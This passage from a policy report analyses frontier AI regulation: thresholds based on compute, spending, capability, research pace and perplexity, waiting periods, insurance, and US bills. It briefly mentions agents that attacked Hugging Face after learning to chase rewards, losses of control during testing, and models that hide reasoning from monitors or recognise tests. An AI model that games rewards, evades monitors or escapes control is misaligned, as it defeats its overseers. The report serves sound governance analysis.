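Compliance with the Protocol was also easier to verify than compliance with AI safety rules would be. Countries report how many tons of each chemical they make and trade, and scientists can measure the gases in the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Outsiders cannot detect in this way that an AI developer has skipped a test or switched off its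 monitoring.

The United States also had reason to act alone, since its government expected that doing so would prevent many skin cancers at a modest cost. Some large chemical companies hoped to sell substitutes. If AI developers expect to lose their lead through restraint and gain no comparable benefit, a treaty of the same design would have to provide much more of the incentive to take part.

### Insurers as private regulators

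Insurers sometimes regulate companies even though they have no official role. In the nineteenth century, American boiler insurers sent inspectors to their customers because every explosion cost the insurers money. The mutual insurer of US nuclear plants requires operators to belong to an industry body that inspects them. In both cases, the insurer could examine the equipment and refuse cover.

Buying insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay for accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh this effect. An insurer can monitor customers, charge careless ones more, require precautions or pay for safety research. But some insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, and others have encouraged companies to treat precautions as a formality or hide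 information that could be used against them in court. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a stake in the question but did not fund the research.

He finds the most potential where an accident could harm many outsiders and cost more than the company could pay. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and has a 1% yearly chance of causing $500 billion in damage. A safeguard that halves that chance is worth $2.5 billion a year to the public, but only $250 million to the developer, which cannot lose more than it has. If the law made the developer insure the first $100 billion, the safeguard would also cut an accurately priced premium by $500 million a year. It would then be worth $750 million a year to the developer, three times as much as before but less than a third of its value to the public.

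An insurance premium also makes the company pay every year for the risk of a remote disaster. That regular cost might affect decisions more than a greater threat of ruin did in the race experiment.

Trout doubts that the market will produce this arrangement by itself. He recommends a law requiring insurance against catastrophic risks, preferably from one specialized insurer owned jointly by the major developers. A single insurer would have no rival to undercut and could learn from all its members' incidents. He would bar a company from using an insurer that it alone owns, because that insurer would have little reason to be strict.

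The main difficulty is setting the premium. If the insurer could not tell good safeguards from poor ones, careful and careless companies would pay about the same, and the extra incentive in the example would disappear. The insurer would also need enough money, perhaps with government support, to survive a disaster at one of its few customers. That support would have to leave the developers with substantial losses of their own, or they would again have less reason to be careful.

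### The limits of the comparisons

Regulators in the four older fields had more time, better measurements and a longer history of failures to learn from.

| | How long an approval or rule stays relevant | What inspectors can measure | Past failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Decades, after about five years of certification | Compliance with detailed design and test rules | Accidents across many millions of flights |
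| Offshore platforms | Years, with regular reviews of the safety case | Leaks, pressures and the strength of equipment | Decades of recorded leaks and injuries |
| Company accounts | About a year | Money, under agreed accounting rules | Many frauds, corrections and bankruptcies |
| Ozone-damaging chemicals | Years or decades | Tons produced and gases in the air | Measured damage to the ozone layer |
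| Frontier AI models | Often months | Test results whose meaning experts dispute | Several serious incidents, but no catastrophe |

A clean record is weak evidence of safety when the feared event is rare. To be 95% confident that the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000 per release, a regulator would need about 3,000 releases without one. If six companies each released ten models a year, that would take 50 years, and results from the early models would be weak evidence about the later ones. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could cite a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, but the certification process missed the danger from MCAS.

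The biggest changes in all four fields also came after visible harm. Deaths, bankruptcies or a hole in the ozone layer weakened opposition and showed regulators what to fix. Studying only these successes can make reform seem more reliable than it is, because disasters in other industries led to a bad rule or none at all.

AI regulators can still learn from smaller failures, as offshore inspectors do when they count gas leaks that never ignite. If all developers used the same method to record events such as OpenAI's losses of control during testing, a regulator could see which precautions had failed and whether escapes were becoming more common. However, a falling count could also mean that a company had stopped looking for such events.

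## What should trigger a stricter duty: compute, spending, capability or pace

A frontier AI law must first define which models or companies face its strictest duties, and from when, whereas an offshore regulator can see which platforms need a safety case. Existing rules and proposals rely on the computing power used in training, company size, the model's abilities in tests, or how fast a company's models improve. A trigger works well if outsiders can measure it, it rises with the danger, and developers cannot easily game it.

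| Trigger | Can an outsider measure it? | Does it track danger? | How could a developer game it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fairly easily, from hardware records and training logs | Loosely, and less well as training becomes more efficient | Shift work into stages that the legal definition leaves out |
| Company revenue or spending | Yes, from audited accounts | Only by identifying who could build a dangerous model | Split the company or relabel spending |
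| Tested capability | Only with access to the model and skilled testers | Most closely, if the tests are good | Test without drawing out the model's full ability |
| Rate of progress | Only with years of internal data | It warns of self-improvement but not of present danger | Choose a favorable baseline, or credit the speedup to something else |

### Training compute

Lawmakers have favored compute, with thresholds of 10²⁶ operations in the American states and 10²⁵ in Europe, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. But a fixed threshold covers less each year because, as Epoch AI explains, better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, barely above the European threshold and far below the American one.

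Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Duties that apply to each model above that line would already miss them. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the line to 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he thinks the company trains more efficiently than they do. But a tenfold cut would offset only about two years of improvement at the rate assumed above.

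### The company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a June 2025 paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes regulating the companies that develop frontier models rather than individual models. The trigger could be, for example, a company's yearly spending on AI research and development. Much of the danger comes from how a company protects its secrets, supervises its research and uses models internally, and a rule tied to one finished model covers these poorly. Bank supervisors likewise examine the whole bank, not only its individual loans.

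McCandlish's disclosure strengthens the case for a spending trigger. Anthropic is clearly a frontier developer, yet most of its recent models fall below the American compute threshold. A spending trigger would also cover the investor-funded laboratories that revenue tests in state laws miss. Auditors already check company accounts, and a law could count affiliated companies together so that developers couldn't avoid the trigger by splitting up.

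Spending is still a poor measure of danger. A company could spend $1 billion a year on self-driving cars and never train a model that helps anyone build a weapon, while a much smaller one could copy a leading model cheaply through distillation. A spending trigger therefore suits duties that make sense for any large developer, such as keeping records and admitting inspectors, but it doesn't help regulators decide when a particular model needs stronger filters. The FRONTIER Act proposed in Congress would sort developers by size, as the state laws do.

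### Tested capability

Tests come closest to measuring the danger itself. For example, a developer might ask novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes such trials as one way to tell whether a model has reached a capability that a company's framework lists in advance.

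Such trials are slow, so a regulator may prefer a score on a standard test, but a test stops distinguishing between models as their scores near the maximum. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge published in 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 reached 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can hardly score above 93%. If a law had set its threshold at 95%, no model would have reached it, however dangerous. A law based on test scores therefore needs to give someone the authority to replace the test.

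A developer can also lower the result by giving the model too little time or too few tools, or by skipping the extra training that would bring out a hidden ability. An outsider who sees only the final score could not tell that this had happened.

### Anthropic's automated-research threshold

How quickly a model's successors arrive may matter more than what the model can do at one moment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) tries to account for this with a threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if the company observes or expects a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that is probably related to automation.

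Anthropic defines a dramatic acceleration as double the normal rate of progress. The normal rate is what the company would expect without much help from AI. Progress must also be double the fastest such rate the company has seen over at least three generations of models. Suppose that in a normal year compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scale-up". Doubling the rate would fit two normal years of progress into one, for an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9).

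This standard is demanding because AI researchers cannot simply create more chips. If compute still only triples in a year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient for an 81-fold gain, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

The company adjusted this definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision addressed cases where AI does much of the work but the overall pace stays the same. For example, progress might slow from ninefold to fivefold a year without AI tools because easy ideas are running out, while the tools keep it at ninefold. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend could continue unchanged and the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. The decision is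 defensible, but if whatever was slowing progress disappeared, perhaps because better chips arrived, progress could jump without an earlier warning. Anthropic remarks in the same revision that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The hardest part is establishing what caused the acceleration. It crosses the threshold only if automation, rather than more staff or compute, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. METR found that Anthropic's development had roughly doubled in speed, but the cause was still open to dispute. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, when AI agents were too weak to explain it. Anthropic's doubling came in late 2025 and may be the same change arriving later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress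 has sped up* supports the point about 2024, since it dates a 90% acceleration across the industry to April of that year. A near-doubling can therefore happen without automated research.

An outsider would struggle to determine how much a developer's work has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it. A rule that halted development at double speed would lead to a long argument over the baseline while development continued. Pace seems better suited to triggering a report to the regulator and an outside review, since a false alarm would then do little harm.

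### What perplexity measures

In November, OpenAI proposed perplexity as a measure, which a company can read directly from its training runs. A language model works through text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity summarizes how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, and lower perplexity means better prediction.

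Take the text "The ship left port", and count each word as one token.

| Next word | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| The | 25% | 50% |
| ship | 12.5% | 25% |
| left | 25% | 62.5% |
| port | 50% | 80% |
| **Perplexity** | **4** | **2** |

The weaker model's four probabilities multiply to 1/256. Because there are four words, we take the fourth root, which is 1/4, and invert it to get a perplexity of 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. The stronger model's probabilities multiply to 1/16, so its perplexity is 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is 1.39 for the weaker model and 0.69 for the stronger one.

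### OpenAI's proposed limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22. They measure how well each model predicts OpenAI's internal code after pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. The last column assumes natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 2.7 |
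| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's underlying intelligence and that later training mostly draws it out. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which pretraining loss, so a test for known dangers may miss the next one. A drop in that loss would still be a sign that new abilities were likely. Pachocki also thinks AI could produce a rush of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, too fast for alignment and monitoring research to keep up.

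He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before crossing it. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes as it works. The limit would then rise, with a new condition for crossing it.

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for similar evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They want a common standard that does not disadvantage the more cautious companies, and they acknowledge that OpenAI's September pause made it less competitive. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) observes that they set no number, deadline or arbiter and gave government no role. It also reports a legal obstacle in the form of a lawsuit that four paying subscribers filed against Anthropic, OpenAI,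 Google and Musk's company, six days after the heads of several companies endorsed a slowdown in September. The suit alleges an agreement that would restrict improvements to the companies' products.

Pachocki concedes that developers use different data, which makes their figures hard to compare, and that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Near that minimum, small reductions in loss could bring large gains in ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset. They worry more that developers could cheat. For example, a model that gives the letter Z zero probability has infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick, but detecting subtler versions would require someone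 to read the training code and data, and perhaps to retrain the model to reveal what the developer had hidden.

Larsen and colleagues also point out that researchers would keep finding better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. If the limit were later lifted, or one company broke it, capability could jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. Thieves could also take the unused methods to a company outside the agreement. Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would gain time and could be improved later.

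### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss is an unreliable basis for a limit, mainly because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index.

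| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The mismatch is smaller among three Claude Sonnet models, which had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also expects that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Among recent Claude models, those with larger pretraining runs showed less misalignment on an automated measure, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that this comparison is hard to interpret because models have become better at recognizing tests.

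The historical data support Kaplan. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a limit on loss would have missed most of the progress in that time. The data since then are more favorable to Pachocki, because pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and the mathematical breakthroughs followed. Kaplan also accepts one of Pachocki's central worries, that more capable base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.1 is also better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Monitors that read that reasoning could therefore become less useful as loss falls.

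Pachocki and Kaplan are closer than their exchange suggests, since Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone. Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, embedded auditors, and a delay before a new model helps build its successor. They disagree about how much further developers can get by improving the training that follows pretraining. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing base models are good enough to be trained into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a perplexity limit would come too late to prevent one.

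### Waiting periods

The delay Kaplan mentions comes from Amodei's November essay, which proposes making it federal law. A developer that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

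Anthropic is trying a shorter version. When a new model advances the frontier, the company will not use it for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen this period over time. Amodei argues that even a brief wait stops a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

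| Proposal | What it would slow | What it would exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Pachocki's perplexity limit | Pretraining of models that predict text better than the agreed limit | Reinforcement learning, and research into better training methods |
| Altman and Brockman's evolving limits | Models that exceed human ability by more than an agreed amount | Everything below a limit they have not yet set |
| Amodei's 60–90 days | Use of a much more capable new model to build its successors | Safety work, and research done with older models |
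| Anthropic's 14-day trial | The same use, inside Anthropic only | Safety work, older models and every other developer |

The exemption for older models limits how much a waiting period slows development. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might accelerate its own development. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because research continued with the previous AI, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. If, as he assumes for argument's sake, six more generations of Claude separate the start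 of self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability, the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

These numbers understate the benefit of a waiting period if the company uses it to look for problems, because evaluators would get time with a model before it could tamper with its successor's training. A waiting period is also easier to check than a claim about acceleration, since an embedded evaluator could compare the date training ended with the records of who used the model and for what.

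Several boundaries would need firm definitions. Otherwise, a developer could use an unfinished model before training officially ends, or release many small updates, none of them "much more capable" than the last. The safety exemption is harder to police. Faster software for running experiments helps a team that builds the next model as much as a team that studies deception, so a law would probably have to restrict the exemption to named projects that an evaluator can see.

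### Stopping just short

Any sharp threshold gives a developer a reason to stop just below it. In France, many labor rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that an unusual number of firms stayed just under that size. An AI developer could plan a training run of 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations to stay under a threshold of 10²⁶, or end a capability test when the model's score approaches the limit.

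Developers who stay below a threshold to avoid stricter duties sometimes make the public safer, as when a company keeps a model from learning how to make a weapon. The threshold fails when a model falls below it but is still dangerous, which can happen if the developer used less compute but better algorithms.

A safety margin helps if someone can say how wide it should be. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer between tested models and a threshold. The company dropped it in 2024 because it judged the science of testing too immature to justify a precise figure. Its current policy instead suggests adding earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with milder duties. If requirements grow in steps, a developer gains less by staying just below any one threshold.

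Some duties need no further threshold once the law has identified a company by its size. Amodei would have frontier developers assess their alignment, monitoring and security whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. Both events have dates, and a developer can avoid them only by not building the model. The model's capability would then determine how strong the safeguards must be.

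The law could also put the burden of proof on the developer, so that a company that cannot show its model is below a capability threshold must treat it as above. Anthropic voluntarily took this approach for biological weapons in 2025. Under such a rule, developers would no longer benefit from weak testing, because an inconclusive result would trigger the stricter duty. The rule would also impose that duty on some harmless models, which is tolerable if the duty is to filter weapons questions but much less so if it is to halt training.

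## Who may stop a developer: proposed regimes and the limits of a new regulator

A trigger determines only when a stricter duty begins. Someone must then judge whether the developer has met it, and someone needs the legal power to stop a developer that has not. In December 2026, no American law clearly gave a federal body that power over frontier models. Several bills would create it, and they differ most in how much they would require of a regulator that does not yet exist.

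### Broad principles first, precise rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to begin with a weak regulator. A principle states an aim, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and lets the developer decide how to achieve it. A rule prescribes conduct, such as testing each model by a specified protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and make a company's obligations clearer, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, but someone has to judge each case.

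Schuett and colleagues recommended that lawmakers start mainly with principles, have regulators and outside parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently build regulatory capacity. Some requirements would become precise sooner than others. A deadline for reporting incidents can be a rule from the first day, while the duty to prevent loss of control may have to remain a principle for years.

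Anthropic's experience supports the warning about early rules. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that under a fixed list of requirements, a company can put 95% of its compliance effort into ones that turn out to matter little, while the list omits some of the biggest risks.

The staged approach depends on seven assumptions, which have aged unevenly.

| Assumption in 2024 | How well it holds in December 2026 |
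|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Mostly. Hacking by AI agents is now well documented, but automated research is not well understood |
| Many safety practices are new | Mostly. Weapons filters have a track record, while outside testers still get past companies' monitoring |
| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Partly. They build the safeguards, but outsiders have found flaws they missed |
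| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Yes |
| Regulators lack expertise and access | Yes in the United States, less so in Britain |
| Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules | Doubtful where the regulator has few specialists |
| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Yes for the largest companies |

The doubtful assumption matters most because judging whether a monitoring system would catch a deceptive agent takes about as much skill as writing a standard for one. A regulator without specialists can do neither, but it can enforce precise procedural rules. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if their assumptions fail. For the United States, that probably means precise rules on records, access and deadlines from the start, with principles only where a qualified assessor can apply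 them.

American states have so far adopted the approach's flexibility without its close oversight, which is close to self-regulation.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most detailed federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in July. It sorts developers into tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

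| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has begun training a model above 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model, and report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over three years | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, and pass a yearly compliance audit |
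| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, over three years | Hire a licensed assessor to judge whether the precautions are adequate |

The assessor is an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the government to assess a developer's safety practices. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would issue the licenses. The assessor could see unredacted records, question staff and examine internal use. It would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. This assessment would go further than Illinois's compliance audit.

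Under this unusual standard, a developer passes if its precautions ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. On a simple reading, a model with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage carries an expected loss of $50 billion, so it could pass if its expected benefits were $60 billion. Benefits are easy to exaggerate, and nobody can measure the 1% reliably. A limit on the risk itself, like the one for offshore refuges, would be harder for a company to argue around.

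If the assessor finds a weakness, the developer has 14 days to describe its planned response. The assessor then gives an opinion on whether that response is enough. But the text sets no penalty for rejecting a recommendation. The government's next step up is an emergency order, which requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", so a developer with poor but not alarming safeguards could continue.

Under the broad emergency power, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict training, release or internal use, and a developer that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million a day. The power has a serious gap because it applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less, so the secretary could not have used the power against them. The under secretary may raise that threshold but not lower it.

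The FRONTIER Act's incident rules are better than the state versions. A developer would have to report stolen weights or loss of control even if nobody was hurt, which would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers have no channel for reporting violations. The public may report incidents confidentially, but this doesn't cover violations such as a skipped test.

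### Bills with stronger powers

Two proposals published around the start of December go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with a version of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan revised in November without Obernolte's formal support.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a license for an advanced model before releasing it. Independent verification organizations would assess the models. The revised FRONTIER Act uses similar organizations but sets no binding federal safety standards.

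The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models against government standards before both internal and public use. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing a model, and could require companies to maintain a stated level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

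The SAFE draft would therefore require the most from government staff. Its emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. At the recent pace, the best score on Epoch's index would rise by about 21 points in that time. Some delay is unavoidable because the agency would have to hire evaluators before it could embed them. Duties that don't need evaluators, such as keeping logs, could start earlier.

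Other proposals give the power to different agencies:

- The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency review models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others. The Hugging Face attack, which prompted the bill, began in a test of an unreleased model.
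- The National AI Charter Act, so far only an outline, would require every AI company to hold a public charter, renewed every ten years. Congress itself would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

A charter covers the whole company, so it is well suited to risks from internal research. But a vote in Congress is a poor way to decide a technical question, and ten years between reviews is far too long for a frontier developer.

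None of these proposals is law. Democrats will control both chambers from January, by 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate according to Lau and colleagues, but President Trump can veto what they pass. In September he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan bills but expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain.

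### What the companies propose

Amodei's June essay proposes a regime modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorizes and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release based on the results, but only because of those four dangers and with protections against political favoritism.

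The June proposal applies to release, so by itself it would not stop a dangerous training run or internal use. Amodei's November essay partly fills that gap by proposing a waiting period before a new model helps build its successors. OpenAI's leaders have called for limits on capability, but they did not say in their November proposal who would enforce them.

| Proposal | Who assesses | What the government could stop | Stronger state laws |
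|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Licensed private assessors | Training, release or internal use, in an emergency | Overridden in three areas |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Licensed private assessors | Dangerous models | Survive |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Any release it has not approved | Survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Release of dangerous models, and growth in capability above a set rate | Survive |
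| Amodei's June essay | A public agency or authorized private testers | Release, for four kinds of risk | Not addressed |

Amodei's proposal is closer to the MONITOR Act than to the lighter FRONTIER Act because, like the MONITOR Act, it would let the government stop a release without an emergency. A company that already commissions outside tests could meet such requirements more easily than most of its rivals. That is a reason to check the details for advantages to Anthropic, but not to reject the idea.

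### What happens when a review runs late

A bill needs a rule for late reviews because the regulator may have too few staff to review every model on time. Suppose, for illustration, that developers release 36 frontier models a year and each review takes a ten-person team 12 weeks. Reviewing them all would take 4,320 person-weeks, or about 83 full-time reviewers working all 52 weeks of the year. A regulator with 40 reviewers could finish only about 17 reviews a year, leaving about 19 models unreviewed.

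If developers may release models the regulator hasn't reviewed, more than half of the year's releases will reach the public unchecked. Companies will also have less reason to prepare for a review they will probably escape, and a developer can avoid review by answering questions slowly until the time allowed runs out. The regulator can limit the damage by reviewing the most dangerous models first, if it can tell in advance which those are.

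If unreviewed models must wait, 19 will be in line at the end of the first year, and a model that joins then will wait about 13 months for its review to start. After two years, 37 will be in line and the wait will be almost 26 months. But developers would drop minor releases long before that, so the staff shortage would limit releases to 17 a year without anyone having chosen that limit. The company at the front of the line could also sell its model for months before a rival could. A developer could keep using a waiting model internally unless the law restricted that too.

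Sorting the releases helps more than either default. Suppose only 12 of the 36 are major advances and receive the full review. Those reviews take 1,440 person-weeks, which leaves 640 for the other 24 models, enough for about five people to spend five weeks on each. The same 40 reviewers can then examine every model, but they need a fair way to identify a major advance and some slack for busy periods such as November 2026.

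The bills differ on what happens when a review is late. Under the American AI Security Act, the National Security Agency has 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer may release the model if the government misses its deadline. The 12-week review in the example would miss even the extended deadline. The agency would need 14 people per model instead of ten to do the same work in 60 days.

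The July FRONTIER Act does not require developers to wait for an assessment before a release. The duty to hire an assessor starts a year after the under secretary first licenses one with capacity to take a client, so it never starts if nobody qualifies. If one small organization qualifies, the year begins for every very large developer, even if that organization can serve only one of them. A better clause would start the duty once licensed assessors could serve all the companies it covers, and set a date by which the government must do the assessments itself if the assessors still lack capacity.

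A license requirement like the MONITOR Act's makes release depend on approval, so a developer presumably has to wait if the regulator has not finished its review. Rules in other fields differ on this. In the United States, companies planning a large merger may usually go ahead if the antitrust agencies do not act within a set period, but a company cannot sell a new drug until it is approved, even if the review is late.

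For frontier models, what happens when the regulator misses its deadline could depend on how dangerous the model is. If the model has crossed a capability threshold, or its developer cannot show that it has not, the developer would have to wait for a decision, perhaps with limited release to vetted customers in the meantime. Developers could release any other model, though the regulator could still restrict it later. In both cases, the review period should start only when the developer has submitted everything the reviewers need.

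Money should not be the main obstacle. Even at $1 million each, 83 reviewers would cost $83 million a year. The June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act authorized $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, plus license fees and higher pay for critical experts, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. But the draft ended CAISI's authority after three years, which would have made it hard to recruit people with secure jobs in industry. The July bill dropped the $100 million a year. It provides fees to run its register of companies but no funds for licensing assessors or judging emergencies.

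### Whether federal law should override the states

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June draft that was the starting point of the debate over state law. For three years, the draft would have preempted state rules on how companies develop models, meaning that federal law would have displaced them. The July bill instead barred states, with no expiry date, from placing new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targeted.

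That version would have banned state rules as soon as it became law but given developers a year to publish a federal framework. In the meantime, California might have been unable to enforce its own framework requirement, with nothing in its place. The bill did preserve general laws that do not target AI developers, so a case like California's against OpenAI could probably have continued.

Trahan's November revision makes the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. This is a large change in a few months, and it matches the other strong bills. It also raises the practical question, posed in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), of who decides whether a state law is "more protective". A state might require faster incident reports but weaker audits. Comparing each duty separately would be simpler than ranking whole statutes.

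Technology companies want one national rulebook. Their trade group, CCIA, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, and estimated that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that, under CCIA's assumptions, most of this sum is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The argument for one rulebook is weak for frontier safety, because the three state laws share most of their wording.

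States can also act if a federal regulator is slow or unwilling to. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the June draft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). They feared that companies would use it to get state protections struck down in court. If Congress wants a single rulebook, it could delay preemption until the federal regulator has licensed enough assessors and started receiving their reports.

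### Capture by the companies

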